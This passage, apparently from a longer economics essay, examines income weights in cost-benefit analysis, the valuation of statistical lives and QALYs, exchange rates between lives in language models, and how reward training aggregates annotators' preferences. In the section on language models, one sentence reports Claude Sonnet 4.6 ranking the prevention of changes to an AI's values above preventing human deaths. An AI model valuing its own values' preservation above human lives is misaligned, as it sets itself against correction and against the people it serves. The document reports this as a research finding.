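The new version took effect for proposed rules in March 2024, so agencies had less than a year to use it. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Agencies went back to counting every dollar equally in the total and describing the distribution separately.

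### Critics and defenders of official weights

The economist Kip Viscusi, and Art Fraas with several co-authors, object, among other things, that official weights of this kind express the social welfare function of a single administration. The American reversal gives this objection some support. The weight on a poorer person's dollar went from as much as 2.64 back to 1 soon after a change of president, without any new evidence about how much good a dollar does.

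Daniel Acland, an economist who defended weighting in 2025, answers that an unweighted sum also uses weights, all of them equal. This amounts to setting η to 0, which is much further from the British range of 1 to 1.5 than the two ends of that range are from each other. If the total is supposed to measure welfare, this is a strong reply. But equal weights have a practical advantage, because they leave officials nothing to adjust. An agency that could choose any η from 1 to 1.5 for each new rule might pick the one that made its preferred option win. A government can remove most of that freedom by setting one value in advance and using it for every project, as the British Treasury tries to do.

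The critics also object that results depend on how analysts group people. Suppose half of a district's residents earn £20,000 and half earn £60,000. Their average income is £40,000, so an analyst who treats the district as one group gives everyone a weight of 1. If she weights each resident separately, the average weight is 1.33 with an η of 1 and 1.60 with an η of 1.4. The weighted benefit of a project that gives every resident £100 is then up to 60% higher. Weighting by area also gives a surgeon in a poor town the same high weight as his neighbours, and a cleaner in a rich town a low one.

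A year's income can be a poor guide to how well off someone is. A student living on her savings might have a recorded income of £2,000. With a reference income of £40,000 and an η of 1.3, her weight would be 49. Analysts can reduce this problem by using spending instead of income, or by capping the weights, but each remedy is another choice that affects the result.

Large weights can also justify very wasteful policies. With the American η of 1.4, a dollar for someone on a quarter of the reference income counts as much as $48 for someone on four times the reference income. A regulation that cost the richer group $40 million and brought the poorer group $1 million would pass. The argument for leaving redistribution to taxes is most persuasive here, since a government could surely give poor people $1 million for much less than $40 million. A limit like the one Harberger suggested, which values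 redistribution at no more than it would cost through taxes, would block the regulation but still let an agency prefer a slightly less efficient project that helped poorer people.

The objection that analysts lack data on who finally benefits is harder to answer. In the example with the landlords, a careless analyst would overstate project B's weighted benefits by more than half. The critics can reasonably say that an unweighted total is less sensitive to this kind of mistake. But an official who cares about distribution and receives only the unweighted total, with a separate description of who gains, still has to guess who ends up with the money, and other people can't check her guess the way they could check one in the analyst's spreadsheet.

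Acland also argues that weighting is practical. The arithmetic is easy once an analyst has divided a project's gains and losses between income groups. The analyst can publish the unweighted total beside the weighted one and report the η at which two options tie. For the two towns, this is 0.37 if commuters keep all the benefits, so almost any estimate of η would lead to project B. If landlords take three-quarters of the gains in the poorer town, the projects tie at about 1.24, in the middle of the British range. An official who saw both figures would learn more by finding out what happens to rents than by commissioning another estimate of η.

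## Valuing lives and health without regard to income

An agency that values a levee by the value of the homes it protects will favour the richer of two communities, as in Liscow and Sunstein's example. If it values the levee by the deaths it prevents, income makes no difference, because most governments put the same value on every death prevented. This rule has few opponents within a single country, but it works less well when poor people have to pay for their own safety, and governments have never agreed on how to apply it across borders.

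### The price of a small risk

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from the same hazard, and each would pay £20 to remove that risk. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call the £2 million the value of a statistical life. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for certain death.

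British officials base their value for preventing a death on surveys, and the current figure goes back to a 1997 study with fewer than 200 respondents. American agencies rely mostly on wages. If workers earn an extra $1,200 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $12 million for one expected death.

Richer people usually pay more to avoid a risk, for much the same reason that they pay more to save an hour. Write S for the wellbeing a person would lose by dying. Removing a small risk r raises her expected wellbeing by r × S, so by the reasoning that gave θ/λ for an hour, she would pay up to r × S/λ. Dividing by the risk gives

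value of a statistical life = S/λ.

Suppose two commuters earn £60,000 and £20,000 and want equally to stay alive. If λ, the marginal utility of income, is 1/income, the richer one will pay three times as much to remove the same risk. The gap is wider if the richer commuter also has a stronger wish to stay alive because their life is more comfortable.

### The dispute over the 1995 climate report

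In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was finishing its second major report. The economist David Pearce led the chapter on the social costs of climate change, with co-authors including Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol. They used estimates that valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and between $100,000 and $150,000 in the poorest. Ten or more deaths in Bangladesh therefore added as much to estimated world damages as one in Germany. Total damages from a doubling of carbon dioxide were estimated at about 1.5–2% of world output.

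Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, organised a protest against the figures. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments rejecting the idea that the value of a life should depend on income. Government delegates met in Geneva that July but failed to agree on a summary of the report. In October they approved one in Montreal stating that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, though the figures stayed in the chapter.

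Pearce defended the numbers as measures of what people will pay to reduce risks, not of what anyone's life is worth. This describes S/λ accurately but, like Nyborg's description of unweighted totals, does not explain why anyone should add the figures up.

The critics also made the good point that rich countries had produced most of the emissions. Asking what a villager in Bangladesh would pay to be safe assumes that she should have to pay to avoid the risk. If she has a right not to be flooded, it is better to ask how much compensation she would accept for bearing the risk, and her income does not limit that amount.

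Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce returned to the problem in 1997 and proposed keeping each country's own values but applying equity weights to all its damages. The effect on deaths depends on two elasticities. If the value of a statistical life rises with income at a rate ε, and the weight falls at a rate η, the weighted value of a death is proportional to

income^(ε − η).

Suppose one country is ten times as rich as another and ε is 1, so each country's value of a statistical life is proportional to its income.

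| η | Weighted value of a death in the poorer country, relative to the richer one |
|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 316% |

With an η of 1, the weights produce the equal values that the critics had demanded. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce concluded that equal values fit many reasonable assumptions about welfare, but not all. The weights also raise the value of the villager's lost crops and flooded house, which a uniform value of life would leave at local prices.

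Official practice did not change much. When the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2023, it still valued deaths in other countries in proportion to each country's income per person.

### One value for everyone in a country

Governments ignore such differences within their own borders. The US Department of Transportation uses a single national value of $13.7 million, in 2024 prices, for each death prevented, regardless of the victim's age, income or means of travel. The British figure is roughly £2 million, and it applies equally to each of the nine deaths that the A428 scheme should prevent. Both governments raise the value as the country gets richer, so income affects how much a death in 2050 counts compared with one today, although a surgeon's death and a cleaner's count the same in any given year.

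Using a uniform value of life, like using a standard value of time, can lead a government to approve things that poorer people wouldn't buy. Suppose a proposed rule would require landlords to fit sprinklers, which would cut each tenant's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 at a cost of £150 per tenant. The tenants in one district earn half the average income, and their own value of a statistical life is £1 million. The sprinklers are worth £100 to each of them but £200 in the official appraisal, so the rule passes. If landlords add the £150 to the rent, each tenant is £50 worse off by her own reckoning. She might have preferred to spend the money on heating or a safer car.

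Cass Sunstein made this objection in 2004 and pointed out that it depends on who pays. If taxpayers on average incomes cover the cost, the tenants get something worth £100 for free. With an η of 1, the tenants' income weight is 2, so their £100 gain counts as £200, more than the £150 cost. If the tenants pay, their £150 also counts double, and the weighted cost of £300 exceeds the £200 benefit.

The objection to equal values is therefore weak in the climate case, at least when rich countries pay to cut their own emissions and many of the people they protect live in poor countries. It is much stronger when a poor country has to pay for the cuts itself, because its government might prevent more deaths by spending the same money on clean water.

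### Income weights on top of a uniform value

The draft of the 2023 American guidance, Circular A-4, would have let agencies correct for income twice by applying income weights to a uniform value of life. Suppose the uniform value is $12 million and median household income is $75,000. With the guidance's η of 1.4, a death in a household earning $25,000 would have counted as about $56 million, and a death in a household earning $1 million as about $320,000.

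In the final version, the budget office told agencies not to put income weights on such values because "they have already been weighted by income". This is exactly right only if ε equals η, so that the two effects of income cancel. The office assumed both were 1.4.

Most American wage studies estimate a lower ε, between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an ε of 0.6, the value for someone on half the median income is $7.9 million before weighting and $20.9 million after multiplying by her weight of 2.64, so the uniform $12 million is too low for her by the guidance's own logic. But the formula S/λ implies that ε can't be smaller than η unless richer people lose less by dying, which is hard to believe. Either the wage studies understate ε or 1.4 is too high for η. A few studies do find an ε of 1.4 or more.

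An agency that used the weights would also have applied them to costs, which largely answers the objection about the sprinklers. When households on half the median income pay for a rule, each dollar of cost counts as $2.64, so the rule passes only if it costs less than $4.5 million per death prevented. If ε is 1.4, these households would themselves pay that amount. If their own value is instead $7.9 million, the agency would reject some protection that they would willingly pay for.

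### Counting years of healthy life

Health services often start by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, rather than putting a price on life. A year in full health has a weight of 1, and a year in poorer health has a lower weight. Researchers commonly find these weights by asking people how many years of life they would give up for better health. If someone considers ten years with a painful illness as good as six healthy years, each year with the illness has a weight of 0.6. A drug that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds two QALYs. If it costs £50,000 more than the existing treatment, the cost per QALY gained is £25,000.

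This calculation does not use income, but a health service with a limited budget still has to decide how much to pay for a QALY. England's health technology agency, NICE, long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000, and the government agreed in late 2025 to raise it to £25,000 to £35,000. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book used £70,000, which was meant to reflect what people are willing to pay, whereas the NICE range is based more on what the health service can afford.

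*A Comparison of Benefit Cost and Cost Utility Analysis in Practice* (Hultkrantz and Svensson, 2012) found a similar split in Sweden. The transport agency valued safety by willingness to pay, while the agency that decides which drugs to subsidise relied mainly on cost per QALY. Income could still affect the drug agency's results, because its guidelines told companies to count production lost to patients' illness using the human-capital approach. This approach normally values lost work at the worker's wage, so a drug that gets surgeons back to work is credited with a larger benefit than one that does the same for cleaners.

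The drug agency, too, considered more than cost per QALY. It gave priority to severe diseases and to patients with few other treatments, and cost-effectiveness seemed to matter little for drugs against very rare conditions. It also rejected drugs for erectile dysfunction that were cost-effective in severe cases.

QALYs also have a fairness problem. Ten extra years of life count as ten QALYs for someone in full health but only six for someone whose disability has a weight of 0.6. Partly for this reason, American law has barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

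### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Nobody publishes an official value of life for a language model, but researchers can estimate how a model trades one life against another from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome with a close relative of the logit model. To compare countries, they varied how many people from each one were saved from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve to each country's results:

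U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people saved. The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If both countries have the same a, and their b's differ by d, the rate is e^(d/a). With a d of 1, it is 2.7 lives to one if a is 1, but about ten to one if a is 0.43. A model that pays little attention to the number of people can therefore show a dramatic exchange rate even if its preference between the countries is mild.

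Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Among lives in the eleven countries, those in Nigeria ranked highest, followed by those in Pakistan and India, and those in the United States ranked last. This order is roughly the reverse of the one in the 1995 climate report. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, puts the value of a Nigerian life at about 20 times that of an American life. Arctotherium ran a similar test by race and sex on other models and found only one that was roughly egalitarian.

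The result depends heavily on which answers the model can choose from. In a test reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the same countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The model may still have preferences, since training may have taught it to give the even-handed answer whenever one is available. The original method also allowed for indifference to some extent. A model with no preference tends to pick the same letter when the order of the options is reversed, and averaging over both orders turns this into a tie. GPT-4o's ranking of countries remained after the averaging.

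The rates also depend on how the question is worded. The original question did not say that the people in the rejected option would die, so a model could read it as a choice between two pieces of good news. A rerun with the published code first gave a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life, which fell to 1.7 when the question stated that the people in the rejected option would die. Letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to one.

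Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes, including translation, different option labels and slight rewording, and the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But a correlation across many outcomes can stay high even when the exchange rate between two of them changes a lot.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found something similar when they varied the task. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. The ratio of the utility of saving a life to that of receiving a large sum of money was less stable, and its highest value across the five settings was typically 1.89 times its lowest. These ratios compare utilities rather than numbers of lives, so the 1.89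 figure isn't comparable with the ten-to-one figure.

Some of the changes were strange. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. A transport department, by contrast, uses the same value of life in every appraisal.

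It is also doubtful that a model's choices reflect a single scale of value. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, and its inconsistencies are only random noise around one ranking, it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of this rule that sampling noise can't explain, including in the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

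One scale can still predict most of a model's answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven newer models, and these correctly predicted about 93% of held-out choices between countries. But the researchers also found a gap between the preferences the models stated and how they behaved. An aid agency that wanted to use a model to rank requests for help would therefore have to test it on actual requests, because its answers to questions about terminal illness could be a poor guide to how it would rank them.

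## How training on human comparisons adds people up

Adding up benefits in pounds gives richer people extra weight, and using a standard value of travel time gives extra weight to people who mind travel less. Reward training also has built-in weights, because the developer fits a single score for each response to the choices of annotators who want different things.

### One score for people who disagree

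Suppose a developer needs a default answer for users who ask about a frightening diagnosis. Response A gives the survival figures straight away. Response B explains the illness gently and offers the figures. Response C declines to discuss it and recommends seeing a doctor. The table shows how much wellbeing each of 100 annotators would get from each response, on a common scale that the developer can't see.

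| | A (blunt) | B (gentle) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 70 annotators | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Each of 30 annotators | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| **Total** | **420** | **590** | **210** |

Suppose 70 annotators slightly prefer a blunt answer, A, to two alternatives, B and C, while another 30 find A very distressing. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A beats B in 70% of comparisons, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C every time.

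The developer now fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each win rate from the gap between two scores. At the best fit, raising or lowering any score slightly no longer helps. For this model, that happens when each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. For response A, the condition is

½ × [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) + 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_C)))] = ½ × (0.7 + 0.7).

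B and C have matching conditions. If C's score is 0, the solution is 1.82 for A and 1.66 for B.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 54% |
| A against C | 70% | 86% |
| B against C | 100% | 84% |

Every prediction is wrong by 16 percentage points, but the errors cancel when averaged for each response.

A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed this way of counting votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that reward training ranks responses by their Borda scores. If a response drawn against itself counts as a tie, every response's average predicted win rate is the same increasing function of its fitted score, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

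The Borda scores here are 70%, 65% and 15%, so the blunt answer (A) ranks first. The gentle answer (B) would bring 40% more wellbeing, because choosing A over B leaves 70 people one point better off each and 30 people eight points worse off each. The training data show only that 70 people preferred A and 30 preferred B, not how much each person gains or loses.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours compromise. The gentle answer, B, is the compromise in this example, but whether it wins depends on which other responses are in the sample. If the developer adds a slightly reworded second refusal, B beats both refusals every time and its Borda score rises to 77%, while A stays at 70%. B now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the developer adds a second gentle answer instead, B's score falls to 60%. Language models often produce many versions of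 the same answer, so accidental changes like these are likely. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that have many near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

Some developers reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The blunt answer would win all of its contests and stay first no matter how many refusals the developer added.

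The Borda result assumes that the developer knows every win rate and that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared features, so it can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because a single set of weights has to fit thousands of comparisons, and fitting the rest well may require getting the unanimous one wrong. Real datasets also tend to have few labels per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result that reward training does follow pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair.

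Sometimes no set of scores can match the annotators' choices. Dong and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. This can happen even if each annotator's own choices are consistent. To win two-thirds of the time, a response must score ln 2, or about 0.69, more than its rival. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts that each response in a pair wins half the time.

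More detailed features let the reward model tell more responses apart, but they also expose more of these cycles. In Dong and colleagues' tests on real preference data, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### What win rates can't reveal

Annotators choose less consistently when they barely prefer one response to another, so their choices give the developer some information about how strong their preferences are. But much of this information is lost when the developer pools different people's choices.

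Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone has the same choice precision, β = 4. Someone who gains 1 from a response picks it 98% of the time, and someone who gains 0.1 picks it 60% of the time. Here are two populations of 100 people choosing between two responses.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 17 people | Each gains 1 from A | Each gains 1 from B |
| 83 people | Each gains 0.1 from B | Each gains 0.1 from A |
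| **How often A wins** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Total utility from A | 17 | 8.3 |
| Total utility from B | 8.3 | 17 |

The best response is A in the first population and B in the second, but the developer sees a tie in both. Collecting labels from more people would not break the tie. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem arises whenever the chance of picking a response is not a linear function of how much better it is. The logit curve flattens at the top, so a person who gains ten times as much from a response can't be ten times as likely to pick it.

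Asking the same people again would help tell the two populations apart. If each person answered this question three times, with independent errors, 21% of the first population would pick A every time, compared with 18% of the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the whole mix of preferences, given some assumptions about their structure. An annotator's response time can also indicate how strongly she feels. But repeated choices don't separate strength of preference from choice precision.

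Another approach is to assume that the problem cases don't occur. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that preferences are symmetric around the average, so for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the response that wins a majority also has the higher average utility, and a small change to the training procedure recovers the correct ranking. In a test on simulated people modelled on real users, the change reduced disagreement with the true average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the assumption rules out cases where a small group has a lot at stake. In the diagnosis example, the method would still rank the blunt answer above the gentle one.

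Aouad and colleagues also work out how much weight standard reward training gives each person in an idealised case where the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution. The fitted preferences are then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's preferences. People with weak preferences get larger weights, because a person's weight is the average over pairs of p(1 − p), where p is her probability of picking the first response in a pair. p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair on which she is undecided and about 0.02 for one on which she picks the same response 98% of the time.

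Once someone's preferences are very strong, doubling their strength roughly halves her weight, so her influence levels off rather than falling to zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the people who care most are ignored in the limit.

### How much wellbeing training can lose

A developer who can't identify the best response might still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a developer could lose in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same β, and that each annotator makes one comparison. Their measure is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers. Even with unlimited annotators, no method can guarantee a ratio below

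(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among many mediocre ones. The first population gives an example if there are a hundred responses. Seventeen people gain 1 from A and nothing from the others, while 83 people gain 0.1 from every response except A. Every pair is a tie, so the developer can only guess. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the guess brings a total gain of 8.3 instead of 17, which is worse by a factor of 2.05. The formula gives 2.07 for a β of 4, and the example would come closer to that if the majority's gains were smaller.

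Standard reward training has a weaker guarantee. If nothing keeps the language model close to its starting point, the worst-case ratio is at most the square of the formula's value, and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | Chance of picking a response that is better by 1 | Best possible guarantee | Proven limit for reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
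| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more consistent. With a β of 1, people make many mistakes, and how often they make them is a good guide to how much they care. With a β of 10, someone who gains half a point from the better response picks it 99% of the time, so their choices look almost the same as those of someone who gains twice as much.

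In practice, developers do keep the model close to its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 4 and most comparisons set A or B against a popular response C, which the language model hardly ever produces. Ninety-three people get a utility of 1 from C, 0.25 from A and 0 from B. The other seven get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. A beats C about 8% of the time, and B beats C slightly more often because the seven strongly prefer it. B therefore gets a higher score than A. Training can't make C common without moving the model too far, so it shifts the model from A towards B, and total utility falls from 23 to 7. In a similar example with a β of 10, total utility falls by a factor of 500.

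A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores, avoids this problem. The developer trains a model whose responses would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model that stays equally close to the starting point. In the example, one of those other models always produces A, which beats B in more than two-thirds of direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, whatever the starting point and whichever pairs the annotators see, though that guarantee is still only a factor of two when β is 4.

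A developer can do better by giving different people different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group of users that the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it to them, the loss for that group almost disappears. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group's ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same mix of coffees from Nash learning. Giving groups different responses doesn't help when a decision has to be the same for everyone, or when people in the same group want different things.

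All these guarantees depend on the assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much anyone can have at stake. Aouad and colleagues show that without this limit, a response can win most comparisons even if it leaves users worse off on average. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from a response and 30% lose some larger amount. With a β of 1, the 70% pick the response 73% of the time, so it wins at least 51% of comparisons however much the others lose. If the others each lose 100, the response still wins, although users are worse off by an average of 29.3.

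### Asking annotators for a price

Travel surveys can measure how strong a preference is because they include a price. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, brought prices into preference training. They asked five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, for the most they would be happy to spend to replace the worse of two chatbot responses with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than just picking a response.

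Whitfill and Slocum want prices because of conflicts between prompts. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but almost anyone would prefer the first. They prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always choose the better model, because someone who cares mostly about the medical answer and someone who cares mostly about style could give the same comparisons.

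With prices, the developer fits the scores so that the gap between two responses is as close as possible to the stated amount:

minimise the sum of (r_better − r_worse − amount)².

Whitfill and Slocum compared this with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the first test, two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. In another test, the researchers trained a chatbot on the real price data.

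| Result | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the annotator preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Chatbot ranked the preferred response first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
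| Chatbot beat GPT-4 on a standard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first test is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information. The chatbot results are weaker evidence because both methods ranked the responses at close to chance, but as expected, training on prices led to somewhat worse style and more correct answers where they mattered. The size of the advantage also depended on the settings. When Whitfill and Slocum let training move the model further from its starting point, the chatbot trained on prices ranked the preferred response first 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained on comparisons.

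In another experiment, the researchers replaced the annotators with an existing reward model and used its exact score gaps as prices. The resulting chatbot earned 50% more reward on average than one trained only on which response scored higher. This is a best case, because the simulated prices had none of the errors that careless annotators would introduce.

The annotators didn't actually pay anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ very much. Still, these annotators had to come up with a number, while travellers in a stated-choice survey only have to accept or reject a price. Some annotators didn't use money at all, and instead treated one improvement as worth 1 and valued the others relative to it.

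### Ann's £10 and Ben's £1

The annotators' amounts varied in scale, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the amounts are. Suppose a developer can make only one of two fixes. Ann would pay £10 for the first and nothing for the second, while Ben would pay nothing for the first and £1 for the second. Ann's standard deviation is £5 and Ben's is 50p.

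| | First fix | Second fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | £10 | £0 |
| Ben | £0 | £1 |
| **Total in pounds** | **£10** | **£1** |
| Ann, rescaled | 2 | 0 |
| Ben, rescaled | 0 | 2 |
| **Total after rescaling** | **2** | **2** |

The first fix is worth ten times as much as the second in pounds, but after rescaling they tie. Any other pair of amounts would also tie, even £1,000 and a penny.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the rescaling with a theorem that multiplying all of a preference's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which model it favours. The theorem applies to Ann's and Ben's preferences separately, but the developer divides Ann's amounts by 5 and Ben's by 0.5 before combining them. Using two different numbers changes how much Ann counts relative to Ben.

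This is less of a problem for Whitfill and Slocum's own purpose, which they say is to satisfy the developer's preference, not to combine the preferences of different people. Their five annotators are then all estimating the same preference, so it makes sense to correct one who exaggerates every difference. But the correction works only if the annotators saw similar prompts, and in the training data, no two annotators valued the same pair of responses. If Ann got the medical questions and Ben got the spelling mistakes, her amounts should be more spread out than his, and rescaling would remove a real difference. On a separate set of shared examples, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

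A developer who wants a total for society has a harder problem. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money, so each extra pound is worth the same to a person. This is reasonable for one person and small amounts, because spending £10 barely changes what her next pound is worth. It is much less plausible between people, because λ, the utility of an extra pound, probably falls with income. If λ is 1/income, the same £10 and £1 could represent very different amounts of utility, depending on people's incomes.

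| What explains the amounts | Ann's gain compared with Ben's | Which total is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is ten times as rich | Equal | The rescaled one |
| They have the same income, but Ann depends on the fix | 10 times as large | The one in pounds |
| Ann has half of Ben's income and depends on the fix | 20 times as large | Neither |

The amounts are the same in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from the data which is true. Ben may also just tend to write small numbers when no one is going to charge him. Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in income and in how people use numbers, but it also removes differences in need, much as a standard value of time removes the difference between a traveller who is in a hurry and one who isn't.

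The developer could ask Ann and Ben what they earn and apply income weights. This would distinguish the first case from the second, but the developer would have to choose a value for η and trust the stated amounts. With an η of 1.3 instead of 1, Ann would have to be only about six times as rich as Ben for their gains to be equal.

Measuring value in units of a reference improvement, such as fixing a broken link, doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose Ann's favourite fix is worth £10 to her and Ben's is worth £1 to him. If repairing a link is worth £5 to Ann and 50p to Ben, each favourite fix is worth two link repairs, so they tie. If repairing a link is worth £1 to both, Ann's fix is worth ten repairs and Ben's is worth one. The developer has only changed the numéraire from money to link repairs, which gives extra weight to anyone who cares little about broken links.

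### Other ways to put people on one scale

Researchers who use only comparisons also have to choose a scale. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to choose between possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. One option might bring more years of life per transplant, while another might let more patients survive the wait. After asking each person about 40 questions, the researchers estimated how much weight that person put on six measures, including life years, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel.

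As with θ and λ, a person's choices reveal only the ratios between her weights. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's weights so that their squares added up to 1, then averaged them across people. They note that combining people requires some common scale, and that they could have made each person's weights add up to 1 instead.

The two scales are equivalent for one person but can lead to different decisions for a group. Suppose there are only two measures, each running from 0 to 1. Ann cares only about life years, and Ben cares equally about life years and survival on the waiting list.

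| | Ann's weights | Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A policy that raises survival by 0.10 and lowers life years by 0.04 passes on the first scale, because Ben gains 0.042 and Ann loses 0.040. It fails on the second, because Ben gains only 0.030 and Ann still loses 0.040. The first scale gives more total weight to people who care about several things. With six measures, it gives someone who cares about all of them equally almost two and a half times the total weight of someone who cares about only one.

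Each scale implies a different comparison between people. If the weights add up to 1, everyone gains the same utility when all six measures go from their worst to their best. If their squares add up to 1, everyone gets the same utility from their own best mix of results, among mixes of the same length. Neither assumption is obviously true. A patient waiting for a heart probably has more at stake than a healthy respondent, but the two count about equally on either scale.

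Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the averaged weights. In simulations, it achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Both scores are calculated with the same averaged weights, so they also depend on the choice of scale. The trained policy did better than the current one on five of the six measures, and that result doesn't depend on how the measures are weighted. The exception was the distance hearts travelled, which increased.

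Ratings have scales of their own. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use the whole range while another stays between 40 and 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a separate line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset.

Someone whose ratings stay between 40 and 60 gets a small slope. When a person has given only a few ratings, the method moves her slope and offset towards the average, because a line fitted to so few points is unreliable. For 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3.

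The correction changes the size of the gaps between a person's ratings but almost never their order. The gaps matter when a developer adds ratings from different people. Raj attributes a small slope to how someone uses the scale, but a person who rates everything between 40 and 60 may not care much which response she gets. The developer can predict her next rating without knowing which explanation is right, but needs to know before combining her ratings with other people's. If she does care little, converting everyone to a common slope would count her mild preferences as heavily as someone else's strong ones.

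## AI objectives with stated weights and limits

When a developer pools everyone's labels to fit one reward model, nobody decides how much each annotator counts. The developer could instead estimate each person's preferences separately and combine them using a rule that other people can read and dispute.

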